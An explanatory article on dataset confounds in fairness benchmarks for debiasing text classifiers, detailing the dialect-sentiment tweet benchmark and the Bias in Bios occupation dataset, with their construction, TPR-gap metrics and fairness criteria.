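# Dataset confounds in fairness benchmarks for debiasing language models

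## What a confounded benchmark is

A text classifier is a program that gives a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as happy or sad for a tweet, or surgeon, nurse or professor for a biography. Researchers train it on examples that already have the correct label, but the wording of these examples often reveals other information too, such as the dialect of a tweet's writer or the gender of a biography's subject. If most of the training tweets in one dialect are happy, a classifier can get many labels right by relying almost entirely on dialect.

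Some fairness benchmarks use data with this property. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. Here the methods are debiasing methods, which alter the data, the training or the finished model so that the classifier stops relying on the demographic property.

A classifier should predict the main-task label, y, and its predictions should not depend on a demographic property called the protected attribute, z. The confound is the statistical dependence between y and z in the training data. The idea comes from the social sciences. In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) call z a confounder when it correlates with both the input and the label. They point out that a model that omits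 z can misjudge how the input relates to the label, a problem econometricians call omitted variable bias. This problem is hard to spot in text classifiers because they may have millions of parameters, too many for anyone to read through.

### Happy and sad tweets in two dialects

Take a training set of tweets, half of them happy and half sad, half in African American English and half in Standard American English. In the version that Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, describe, 80% of the happy tweets are in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. That gives four combinations of label and group, or cells:

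| | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Both labels are equally common and so are both dialects. The skew lies only in the combinations.

A classifier could ignore what a tweet is about and answer "happy" for every tweet in African American English and "sad" for every tweet in Standard American English. On data with this skew, it would be right on 40 + 40 = 80% of the tweets. On data with 25% in each cell, it would be right on 50%, no better than chance. In both cases it gets every tweet right in two cells and every tweet wrong in the other two, so its accuracy differs only because the cell sizes differ.

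Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average error over all training examples. Each tweet counts once, so a cell with 40% of the data weighs four times as much as a cell with 10%, and a rule that fails only in the small cells adds little to the average error. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the average risk can be low even when a model relies on the shortcut from attribute to label.

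On skewed data, a tweet's dialect can outweigh its words. Suppose the words, leaving dialect aside, favour "sad" over "happy" by three to one. If 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones are in African American English, Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by four to one in favour of "happy" for a tweet in that dialect. The combined odds are four to three for "happy", so the classifier with the lowest possible average error labels the tweet "happy", which is wrong if the tweet is sad. If every combination of dialect and mood had the same number of tweets, dialect would not change the odds and the classifier would label the same tweet "sad". Because relying on dialect is part of the optimal solution on skewed data, a better optimiser would not remove the shortcut.

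A classifier of this kind isn't given the dialect and has to infer it from the text. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) measured how well a small recurrent network could do this. Trained directly on dialect, the network recognised it in 83.9% of tweets. If its dialect errors are unrelated to sentiment, predicting sentiment from dialect alone would score about 70% on the skewed data. When trained on sentiment, the network reached 67.4% with equal cells and 79.5% with the 80/20 skew. Neither sentiment cues alone nor dialect alone would account for the 79.5%, so the network very likely combined them, much as the calculation above predicts.

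A model may also rely on a demographic cue because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and the cue is often the simpler pattern. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small case. The true label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither is informative alone, but a third input agrees with the label most of the time. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. When the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the data grow in dimension, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to 0% on the exceptions, even with enough data to learn the true rule had the shortcut been absent. For a fixed share of exceptions, as in the table, they have only preliminary evidence that the network eventually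 learns the true rule too, though it does not forget the shortcut.

Using a larger model does not fix the problem by itself. The 2020 paper *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* reports that models trained without extra weight on the small cells do badly on their worst cell, regardless of model size.

A confound in the data makes a shortcut available, but only testing can show whether a given model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edited suspicious surface patterns out of texts and checked whether the predictions changed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and its close relative RoBERTa relied on six. In sentiment classification of reviews, they found patterns that correlated with the labels, but the model relied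 on none of them. Yang and colleagues found a similar difference between tasks in language-model agents that choose between tools. A tag that accompanied factual questions in training later raised the rate of needless web searches on maths problems by up to 39 percentage points. Tags attached to maths questions, with the same imbalance, had no comparable effect on use of the code tool. The agents had learned the search task well but had made little progress on the maths.

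For this reason, Bell and colleagues require that ordinary training first produce the failure the benchmark is meant to measure, which is a clear difference in accuracy between groups. Ordinary training on ImageNetBG, one of the image benchmarks they examined, produced almost no difference, so a debiasing method has little to correct there.

### Encoder, representation and probe

Many debiasing methods work inside the classifier, which Elazar and Goldberg write as c(h(x)). The encoder h turns the text x into a list of numbers, called the representation, and the final classifier c predicts the label from it. A probe is another small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on the representations to predict some other property, such as dialect. Belinkov (2021) describes the general scheme in *Probing Classifiers*.

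If a newly trained classifier can recover z from the representation better than chance, the attribute has leaked. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiment, where chance was 50%, dialect leakage was 73.5% after training on skewed tweets. It was still 64.5% after training on equal cells, where label frequencies are the same in both dialects, so leakage can occur without a confound. Leakage also does not prove that the original model uses the attribute. Belinkov stresses this point about successful probes, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeat it in their survey of current methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The opposite result is more informative. If nothing about z can be recovered from the representation, the prediction cannot depend on z, since c has no other input.

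### The TPR gap and three criteria of fairness

To see bias in the predictions themselves, researchers compare how often the classifier is right about members of the same class in different groups. The true positive rate (TPR) for group z and class y is the share of that cell which the classifier assigns to the correct class. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, the work that introduced the biographies dataset, define the gap as a simple difference:

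$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} = P(\hat{y} = y \mid z, y), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_{z,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{z',y}$$

where ŷ is the predicted label and z′ the other group. There is one gap per class, and its sign shows which group the classifier serves better. Han and colleagues drop the sign and keep the size.

A classifier that recognises 90% of the happy tweets in African American English and 60% of those in Standard American English has a gap of 0.3 for the class "happy". The dialect-only classifier from the table has the largest possible gaps, 1 for "happy" and −1 for "sad". These gaps are the same on the skewed data as on equal cells, because each rate is calculated within a single cell and doesn't depend on the cell's size. The classifier's accuracy, however, is 80% on the skewed data and 50% on equal cells.

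The gap corresponds to one of several formal criteria of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, compare the main ones, using loans as their example:

- Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in both groups, whatever the true labels are. Equal shares of both groups get the loan.
- Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same true label, predictions do not depend on the group. Those who would repay are approved at equal rates in both groups, and so are those who would default.
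- Equal opportunity keeps only the first half of that demand: those who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups.

Demographic parity has two defects, in their account. A lender could satisfy it by accepting the same percentage of applicants from each group, even if those accepted were qualified in one group and unqualified in the other. It also rules out a perfect classifier when the true label correlates with the group. On the skewed tweet data, for example, a classifier that made no errors would label 80% of the tweets in African American English happy and 20% of those in Standard American English, violating demographic parity by 60 percentage points. A perfect classifier satisfies both equalized odds and equal opportunity.

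A TPR gap measures departure from equal opportunity, treating each class in turn as the favourable outcome. With only two labels, zero gaps in both classes also give equalized odds, because every sad tweet the classifier misses is one it labels happy. With 28 occupations, zero gaps no longer guarantee equalized odds. A classifier might correctly identify 80% of both female and male surgeons, but label the remaining women as nurses and the remaining men as physicians. The gap for surgeons would be zero even though the errors differ by gender.

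Recent work on the biographies uses both kinds of measure, and the names do not always make clear which kind is meant. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports the TPR gap as the "Equality of Opportunity GAP". *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses the distance between the occupations predicted for women and those predicted for men, which is closer to demographic parity. By that measure, the language model SmolLM2-1.7B has a gap of 13.3% with an accuracy of 28.7%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B has a gap of 28.3% with an accuracy of 47.1%. The smaller gap does not show that SmolLM2-1.7B is fairer in the sense of equal opportunity, because women and men in the data hold different occupations, and even a perfect classifier would have a gap above zero.

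All of these criteria depend only on the joint statistics of label, group and prediction, so they cannot show why a gap arises, a limit that Hardt and colleagues acknowledge. A classifier may do worse on one dialect because it relies on the confound or because its encoder handles that dialect poorly. Han and colleagues trained on tweets with no link between dialect and sentiment and still found average gaps of roughly 0.10 to 0.18 across the methods they tried. Some of the gap on a confounded benchmark therefore comes from something other than the confound.

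### Natural, controlled and perfect confounds

Benchmarks differ in where their confound comes from, and this decides what a researcher can learn from them.

The biographies have a natural gender imbalance, with some occupations mostly female and others mostly male. Researchers can use such data to test how a classifier behaves under real-world imbalances, and whether it makes more errors on the gender that is already rare in an occupation. The data are poorly suited to isolating the cause of a gap in errors between genders, because an occupation with few women may also have few biographies overall, or biographies written in a distinctive way, and any of these could affect the gap.

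In a controlled imbalance, the researcher sets the proportions by resampling, drawing more tweets from some cells and fewer from others without changing any label. If both labels and both dialects stay at 50%, one number, s, describes the table. Two cells each hold s/2 of the data, and the other two each hold (1 − s)/2. The correct weight for dialect in the odds calculation is then s/(1 − s), which is 1 at s = 0.5, 4 at s = 0.8 and 9 at s = 0.9. The researcher can raise s in steps and measure how much bias each step adds, while keeping the source of tweets constant. The researcher can also train at one value of s and test at another, since the population may change after a classifier is deployed. Landeiro and Culotta designed their experiments around this kind of change and found that accuracy can fall quickly when the link between z and y shifts. The resampled data are somewhat artificial,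 because real data rarely have such symmetrical cells.

At s = 1 the confound is perfect and two cells are empty. Every happy tweet is in one dialect and every sad tweet is in the other or, with biographies, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The labelled data do not show whether the task is to recognise mood or dialect, because both rules fit every example. Giving more weight to the rare cells, an obvious remedy at s = 0.8, is now impossible because they contain no examples and the weight s/(1 − s) is infinite.

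Under perfect confounding, the question therefore becomes whether a method can remove the shortcut using knowledge from outside the labels, such as a person's judgement about which features of a text are relevant to an occupation. Testing this still requires a test set with examples in all four cells, which the researcher must withhold from the method until the final evaluation.

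## Occupation classification from biographies

In Bias in Bios, the dataset with the natural gender imbalance, a classifier uses a short biography to predict which of 28 occupations a person has. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose this task because recruiters often browse candidates' websites to find out their current occupation. Software that automates this could affect who hears about a job.

### From web pages to labelled biographies

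The biographies come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched the plain-text files of sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with a name and a job title, as in "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". A line matched if it began with two capitalised words, then "is a" or "is an", then an optional modifier and a title from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' list of occupations. They used a small part of the archive to find the 28 most frequent occupations and merged some variants, so an economics professor counts as a professor.

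"Bias in Bios" treats two biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation match and the middle names do not conflict. Removing duplicates left 397,340 biographies, which range from 18 to 194 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks), with a median of 72.

The opening sentence supplies the occupation label, so the classifier receives only the text after it. For Nancy Lee, whose label is "nurse", that text mentions her degree and her experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender label comes from the pronouns, since English biographies are usually in the third person. Microsoft published the code for this procedure, with notes that describe the gender field as "binary for simplicity".

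The researchers then split the data within each occupation, with 258,370 biographies (65%) for training, 39,635 (10%) for validation and 99,335 (25%) for testing. They wanted validation and test sets large enough to include a reasonable number of biographies for every combination of gender and occupation.

The dataset also has a "scrubbed" version, which leaves out the person's first name and eleven words: he, she, her, his, him, hers, himself, herself, mr, mrs and ms. The paper calls these explicit gender indicators.

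### How uneven the occupations are

Han and colleagues give training-set counts for a slightly smaller version of the data, with 257,478 training biographies. These are some of the 28 occupations:

| Occupation | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitian | 2,384 | 183 | 92.9% |
| Nurse | 11,189 | 1,127 | 90.8% |
| Model | 4,027 | 840 | 82.7% |
| Psychologist | 7,415 | 4,530 | 62.1% |
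| Physician | 13,156 | 13,492 | 49.4% |
| Professor | 34,618 | 42,130 | 45.1% |
| Attorney | 8,105 | 13,064 | 38.3% |
| Architect | 1,554 | 5,014 | 23.7% |
| Software engineer | 709 | 3,783 | 15.8% |
| Surgeon | 1,308 | 7,521 | 14.8% |
| Rapper | 88 | 823 | 9.7% |

Women make up 46.1% of the training set, so the overall balance hides most of the gender skew within occupations. The occupations also differ greatly in size. There are almost 480 times as many male professors as female rappers, and gaps calculated from very small groups are noisy.

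About 30% of the biographies belong to professors, so a classifier that always answered "professor" would be about 30% accurate. Its TPR gap would be zero in every occupation, because it would correctly classify every professor and nobody else, regardless of gender. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless accuracy is well above 30%.

By the counts above, someone who knew only a person's occupation and guessed its more common gender would be right 62.7% of the time, compared with 53.9% for always guessing "male". Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness in language processing, gives the first figure as 62%. In the tweets with the 80/20 skew, knowing the sentiment raises the accuracy of the same kind of guess from 50% to 80%. The confound in the biographies is therefore much weaker on average, although for dietitians,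 nurses and rappers it is stronger than in the tweets.

Jourdan infers that a classifier that predicts every occupation correctly would have 62% gender leakage from its predictions alone. Leakage at this level is therefore not a sign that the classifier uses gender, and reducing it further would make the occupation predictions less accurate.

### The 2019 experiments

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three classifiers, each once on the full text and once on the scrubbed text. The first used a bag of words, which records the words in a biography but not their order. The second averaged the biography's word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. Both passed their representation to a logistic regression, a simple linear model. The third was a recurrent neural network that reads the words in sequence and gives each an attention weight, which sets its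 contribution to the representation.

For every occupation they calculated the gap as the women's TPR minus the men's, and compared it with the share of women:

| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change in the pronoun swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

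In occupations where women are rare, the classifiers tend to miss women more often than men, and the reverse holds where men are rare. The share of women accounts for 67% to 74% of the variation in this gender gap on full text and 50% to 55% after scrubbing, based on the squared correlations.

Bayes' rule may explain this. Surgeons and physicians have similar biographies but very different gender shares. In the training data, physicians outnumber surgeons by 1.8 to one among men and by ten to one among women. For "surgeon" to be the better guess, the rest of the biography therefore has to favour it by more than 1.8 to one for a man and more than ten to one for a woman. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention this pair as a case where the classifier may be using gender to tell similar occupations apart. As with the tweets, doing so can lower the classifier's average error.

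A correlation measures how closely the gap follows the share of women, not how large the gap is. Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, measured its size with a similar recurrent network and a somewhat longer list of words to delete. Scrubbing these words reduced the average absolute gap from 0.091 to 0.070, leaving about three quarters of it, and reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%.

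The last column of the table comes from a test of the explicit gender indicators. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies, swapped the other indicators (such as "she" for "he" and "his" for "her"), and checked which predictions changed. The word-embedding classifier's predictions changed for 12.2% of the biographies, or about 12,000 people. Some of the changes follow stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier classified some female rappers and male paralegals correctly only after the swap. Before the swap, it had classified 14.7% of those rappers as models and 7.1% of those paralegals as attorneys.

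Some of the predictions counted in these percentages may have changed only because a name was missing, since the test removes names and swaps pronouns together. The test also leaves words such as "husband" in place, so it cannot capture the full influence of gendered language. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the test shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography used the other pronouns, not what it would predict if the person were of the other gender, because much else in the biography might then differ too.

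### How a gap compounds an imbalance

In the test set, 14.6% of surgeons are women. The bag-of-words classifier, using the full text, correctly identifies 54.5% of the female surgeons and 71% of the male ones. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, it would identify about 80 of the 146 women and about 606 of the 854 men. A recruiter who contacted only the surgeons it identified would reach a group that is 11.6% women, down from 14.6%.

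De-Arteaga and colleagues state the general result as a short theorem. If a group makes up less than half of an occupation and has the lower TPR, its share among the correctly classified members is smaller than its share of the occupation. The proof is an application of Bayes' rule. With π for the share of women in the occupation,

$$\frac{P(\text{woman} \mid \text{correctly found})}{P(\text{man} \mid \text{correctly found})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{women}}}{\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{men}}}$$

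For surgeons, the first factor is 0.171 and the second is 0.768. Their product is 0.131, which corresponds to a share of 11.6%. The share falls whenever the second factor is below one, whatever π is. Requiring the group to start below half only ensures that the fall worsens an existing imbalance.

The theorem covers only people whom the classifier labels correctly. A real list of "surgeons" would also include some mislabelled physicians and professors, who could shift the list's overall gender balance in either direction.

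Repeated use makes the effect larger. If the same two rates applied five times in a row, each time to the surgeons found in the previous round, the share of women would fall from 14.6% to about 4.4%. De-Arteaga and colleagues ran a similar simulation with the recurrent network, and the imbalances grew over ten rounds. In their version, the gap also changed with the share of women, following the trend across occupations. A real profession also has new entrants and other routes to a job, so the simulation is more an illustration of the mechanism than a forecast.

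The paper connects the result to compounding injustice, the idea in political philosophy that people have a general moral duty not to harm someone through an action that builds on and worsens an earlier injustice to that person. The argument applies to the classifier only if past discrimination caused the original imbalance, which the biographies cannot establish.

A more accurate classifier does not necessarily have a smaller gap. Jourdan compared a bag-of-words model, with 79.1% accuracy, and DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, with 86%. The gap for surgeons was wider with DistilBERT (−0.223) than with the bag-of-words model (−0.178). This is only one occupation and one pair of models, but it is consistent with the idea that better optimisation does not protect against a confound.

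### What scrubbing leaves

De-Arteaga and colleagues compare scrubbing to the curtain in a blind orchestra audition. The sound of a candidate's shoes can still reveal their gender behind the curtain, so orchestras also roll out a carpet or ask candidates to take off their shoes.

To test whether scrubbed biographies still carry such traces, they trained classifiers to predict gender on 42,000 biographies, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men from each of 21 occupations, so that occupation could not help predict gender. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the recurrent network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. They report keeping every occupation with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender, but only 15 occupations pass that threshold in the counts from Han and colleagues, so the exact make-up of the sample is unclear. This doesn't affect the conclusion as long as the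 genders were balanced within each occupation.

Prost and colleagues got a similar number by probing the representation inside their occupation classifier. They recovered gender with 86% accuracy when the classifier was trained on full text and 68% when it was trained on scrubbed text. However, they report no balancing, and occupation alone predicts gender with about 62% accuracy. Much of the 68% may therefore come from information about occupation, which a good occupation classifier has to keep.

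De-Arteaga and colleagues used the recurrent network's attention weights to look for the words responsible. In the network trained to predict gender, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" consistently received the most attention. They then checked the weights of the same words in the occupation classifiers. In every occupation, the classifier trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight than the one trained on full text. It seems to have relied on proxies once the pronouns were gone. The evidence is indirect, because an attention weight does not show how the prediction would change without the word. The network also gave weight to "women" in occupations with little or no gap, so using gender information does not always produce a gap.

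The network trained on scrubbed text had no examples of "she" in its training data. Yet when De-Arteaga and colleagues gave it full text, it placed much more attention on the word than the network trained with pronouns did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which let a network respond to an unseen word based on what it has learned from similar ones. Anyone who trains on scrubbed text therefore has to scrub the text at deployment as well.

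Deleting more words would help only up to a point. Very many words correlate with gender to some degree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that deleting all of them is not feasible.

These traces also affect how a classifier treats different women. In *Social Norm Bias*, Cheng and Mackey (2021) trained a model to tell "she" biographies from "he" biographies after scrubbing, weighting both genders equally within each occupation. The model was 68% accurate, and they used its output to score how typical a biography is of those written about women. The score reflects familiar gender norms, since the model's word weights correlate at 0.68 with people's ratings of how feminine or masculine those words are.

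Among the women in each occupation, they then compared this score with the occupation classifier's confidence in the right answer. In occupations with few women, the classifier tended to be more confident about women whose biographies read more like men's. Across occupations, the relationship between score and confidence varied with the share of women, with a correlation of 0.80 for a bag-of-words model and 0.46 for BERT. Setting separate decision thresholds for each gender eliminated the TPR gap but left these correlations unchanged, because it does not change how people are ranked within a gender. A classifier can therefore have no TPR gap and still penalize women who write in a more typically feminine way.

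### Possible sources of the remaining gap

If a classifier recognises surgeons of one gender more often than the other from scrubbed biographies, and the gap is not due to chance variation in the test set, then the women's and men's biographies must still differ in their mix of words. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two explanations: men and women may present themselves differently, or they may have different specialisms within an occupation.

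Cheng and Mackey cite outside evidence that women and men are presented differently: Wikipedia biographies of notable women dwell more on family and romantic life, and letters of recommendation describe women as more communal and less assertive than men. Other people wrote those descriptions, and the same may be true of many web biographies, since nobody knows which ones the subjects wrote themselves.

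Differences in specialism could produce a gender gap even if everyone described their work in the same way. Suppose the female surgeons mostly performed breast surgery and the male surgeons mostly performed orthopaedic surgery. The biographies labelled "surgeon" might then contain far more orthopaedic vocabulary, and a classifier trained on them might identify breast surgeons less reliably.

Unequal sample sizes increase the effect of either difference. The training data have 7,521 male surgeons and 1,308 female ones, so the classifier fits the men's vocabulary more closely. On scrubbed text, unequal sample sizes alone cannot create a gap, because if the men's and women's biographies were alike, whatever the classifier learned from the men would work equally well for the women.

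Researchers cannot separate these sources using the dataset alone, because each record contains a text, an occupation and a gender, but no field for the person's specialism, their seniority or the author of the biography. A woman's biography may mention a children's hospital because she works in paediatrics or because she chose to mention one part of a broader career. A researcher can equalise the numbers by resampling and see how much of the gap disappears, but the remaining gap would still combine the effects of presentation and specialism.

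Cheng and Mackey made a partial attempt to separate them. "Computer" is a slightly masculine word in these data, but it is also a legitimate cue for recognising software engineers. They therefore marked a word as relevant to an occupation if it was unusually common among both the women and the men in that occupation, and rebuilt their femininity score from the remaining words, about 40% of the vocabulary. The correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.52 for the bag of words, and from 0.46 to about zero for BERT. This suggests that occupational vocabulary explains only part of the pattern for the bag of words, but it may explain all of it for BERT. The check is weakest for specialisms that almost only women practise, where it would be most useful, because their vocabulary may not be unusually common among men and would then count as irrelevant to the job. It also concerns only how women are ordered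 within an occupation, not the gap between women and men.

The distinction affects what a debiasing method should do. If a classifier relies on the word "husband", the obvious remedy is to make it ignore that word. If it fails to recognise a specialism, it needs more examples of that specialism, and removing gender information may not help.

### Pronoun labels and the link to hiring

Pronouns are a reasonable but limited source of gender labels. In *What's in a Name?*, Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) call gender labels taken from pronouns "(likely) self-identified", which holds only if the subject wrote or approved the biography. They also added a race label, inferred from statistics on first and last names, and warned that inferring race or gender can be inaccurate and reductive. The pronoun label is the safer of the two because it comes from the biography itself. But it has only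 two values, so the dataset has no category for people who use other pronouns, and Cheng and Mackey had to collect a small set of biographies with nonbinary pronouns separately. They also point out that a pronoun is a proxy for several things, including a person's gender identity, how they express it and how far they follow gender norms.

The biographies are an imperfect substitute for job applications. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people with online biographies differ from the wider workforce, but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems fair for the claim that a classifier can compound an imbalance, which needs only an example and a proof. It is harder to accept for the size of the effect, because professors make up 30% of the biographies, a much larger share than in most labour markets.

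The task also differs from hiring. The classifier predicts a job title that researchers have removed from the biography of someone who already has that job, so the data contain no applicants or hiring decisions. The gap for surgeons is the difference in how often the classifier recognises women and men who are already surgeons. This is relevant to whether recruiters find these women, but not to how anyone judges their suitability.

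Later papers sometimes misdescribe the source of the biographies. *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers* (Jourdan, Kaninku and colleagues, 2023) presents the data as over 400,000 LinkedIn biographies and the task as job recommendation. Two of the people who built the dataset worked at LinkedIn, but the text came from Common Crawl. LinkedIn profiles would have matched recruitment more closely than biographies collected by a general web crawler.

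### Versions in circulation

Microsoft published code that rebuilds the dataset from the Common Crawl archives in about four days on a 64-core machine. Many researchers instead download ready-made copies, which are not all the same.

The Hugging Face copy of the dataset by De-Arteaga and colleagues has 257,478 training, 39,642 validation and 99,069 test biographies. The training figure matches the counts in the table above. The uploaders say 5,557 biographies had become unavailable, but the three splits total 396,189, only 1,151 fewer than the original 397,340. The missing biographies are too few to change the gender shares much, though they could matter in the smallest cells.

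The treatment of gender words is a bigger difference. The original code produces both a full and a scrubbed text, but the Hugging Face copy has a single text field called "hard text". According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), which used these texts as prompts for an image generator, this field keeps names and pronouns. Anyone who wants scrubbed text from this copy has to scrub it themselves, and the lists of words people remove vary. Cheng and Mackey also deleted "dr" and "ph", which probably indicate occupation more than gender. Jourdan removed email addresses, web links and repeated punctuation.

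Other researchers changed the split or the selection of biographies. Prost and colleagues divided the data 70/15/15. For some experiments, Han and colleagues resampled the training data to about 30,000 biographies, roughly 1,000 per occupation. *medical-bios* keeps 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations and adds annotators' notes for 100 of them on which words justify the label. Experiments on perfect confounding use a version with only nurses and professors. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports 72.4% accuracy for the language model Llama-3.1 on a "lightweight" version. That is lower than the 2019 recurrent network's 81.8%, but the figures come from different selections of biographies, and the older network was trained on the task.

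## Sentiment classification with a dialect confound

Researchers set the imbalance in the dialect-sentiment benchmark themselves, whereas the gender imbalance in the biographies came with the data. Elazar and Goldberg built the first version because they knew of no public dataset on credit, insurance or hiring that had text, a task label and a protected attribute. They used tweets instead, and chose sentiment as a task because it has no inherent link to the writer's race.

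The tweets were labelled automatically, not by human readers. The dialect label comes from a statistical model of neighbourhoods and words, and the sentiment label comes from the emojis the writers used.

### The dialect label

The tweets and their dialect scores come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). Blodgett, Green and O'Connor wanted a large sample of African American English as people write it online. They started from location because keyword searches, which earlier researchers had used, may miss much of how people use the dialect.

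Their archive held 16 billion tweets from 2013. About 90 million had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To focus on casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or at least three hashtags, and all tweets by users with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users.

For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up what percentage of residents in the block group it was sent from were non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged these figures over all of an author's tweets. The result, written π<sub>u</sub> for author u, describes the places an author tweets from. They call it a "rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics, because treating it as the probability of the author's race would require strong assumptions.

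The second step brings in the words. The model has four word lists, one for each demographic group, and each list assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Each tweet m mixes the lists in its own proportions, θ<sub>m</sub>, which tend to resemble the author's neighbourhood figures. For each position t in the tweet, the model picks a list k<sub>t</sub> and then a word w<sub>t</sub> from that list:

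$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha\,\pi_u), \qquad k_t \sim \theta_m, \qquad w_t \sim \phi_{k_t}$$

The Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions, φ<sub>k</sub> holds the word probabilities of list k, and α controls how closely a tweet has to follow the neighbourhood. Nobody knows in advance which words belong to which list, so the fitting procedure goes through the corpus 300 times and reassigns each word at random, with probabilities that depend on all the other assignments. Leaving out some smoothing terms, the chance that a word goes to list k is proportional to

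$$(\text{frequency of the word in list } k) \times (N_{mk} + \alpha\,\pi_{uk})$$

where N<sub>mk</sub> is the number of other words in the tweet that are currently assigned to list k.

With α set to 10, the neighbourhood counts as much as ten extra words. The tweets that Blodgett and colleagues sampled averaged 9.4 words, so the neighbourhood and the rest of the tweet have about equal weight in placing a word. A distinctive word can outweigh both. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", is about 931 times as frequent in the African-American list as in the other three combined. Suppose it appears in a ten-word tweet by someone whose neighbourhood is 10% African-American, and the other nine words are assigned to other lists. The second factor then favours the other lists by 18 to one, but the word's frequency favours the African-American list by 931 to one, so the combined odds are about 52 to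 one for the African-American list.

The model scores each author and each tweet by the share of words it assigns to the African-American list. A tweet from a mostly African-American neighbourhood can therefore score low if its words are typical of other lists, which lets the model handle authors who switch between dialects.

The four lists do not all work as intended. An early version with two lists put Spanish words in the African-American one. With four lists, Spanish and other foreign words ended up mostly in the "Asian" list. Use of that list correlates at only 0.29 with the Asian share of the neighbourhood, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three. Blodgett and colleagues therefore limited their released collections to users with less than 5% of their words in the Hispanic and Asian lists combined. Users who scored at least 80% on the African-American list contributed 830,000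 tweets, and those who did so on the white list contributed 7.3 million.

### The sentiment label

Elazar and Goldberg made two lists of emojis and simple emoticons, one associated with positive feelings (such as :) and :D) and one with negative feelings (such as :( ). They labeled a tweet happy if it had symbols from only the positive list and sad if it had symbols from only the negative list. They discarded tweets that had symbols from both.

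They then deleted the emojis from the text because these would reveal the sentiment label. They also removed duplicates and tweets with fewer than three tokens.

The method can label any number of tweets with almost no effort, but the remaining text does not always show the writer's mood. The recurrent network's 67.4% accuracy on equal cells looks low for a choice between happy and sad. Elazar and Goldberg read the tweets it got wrong and found that many were ambiguous. For example, the network labelled "I can't take Amanda seriously" negative, but the writer had used a positive emoji. Judging from the words alone, the writer could have been annoyed or amused.

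### From scored tweets to a benchmark

For the dialect label, Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets with a confidence above 80% for one of the two dialects. They describe this confidence as the probability of the author's race, but the underlying score is a share of words, so 80% does not mean that four in five such authors are black.

Their main version has 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, with both labels balanced. They made the version with the 80/20 skew because they considered perfect balance unrealistic. Their example is a set of CVs in which managers and non-managers are equally common, but women are rare among the managers.

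Later researchers mostly use a smaller split, called Moji in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022). Its 100,000 training tweets have the 80/20 skew, with 40,000 tweets in each of the two large cells and 10,000 in each of the two small ones. The development and test sets have 8,000 tweets each, with 2,000 in every cell. Dialect therefore predicts sentiment in the training data but not in the development or test data.

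### What the dialect label measures

The model assigned dialect labels based partly on the words, which are also the classifier's input, so group membership is unusually easy to detect. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledge this, calling the data an "extreme case" in which the language is very predictive of the protected attribute.

They also ran experiments on a second collection of tweets, in which annotators had determined the gender and age of 436 users from outside information such as LinkedIn profiles, names and photographs. The same kind of network that recognised dialect in 83.9% of tweets recognised gender in only 67.7% and age group in 64.8%. The difference may not all be due to the labelling, because dialect may show more clearly in writing than gender or age does. A method that hides dialect poorly here might do better with an attribute that is harder to detect in the text.

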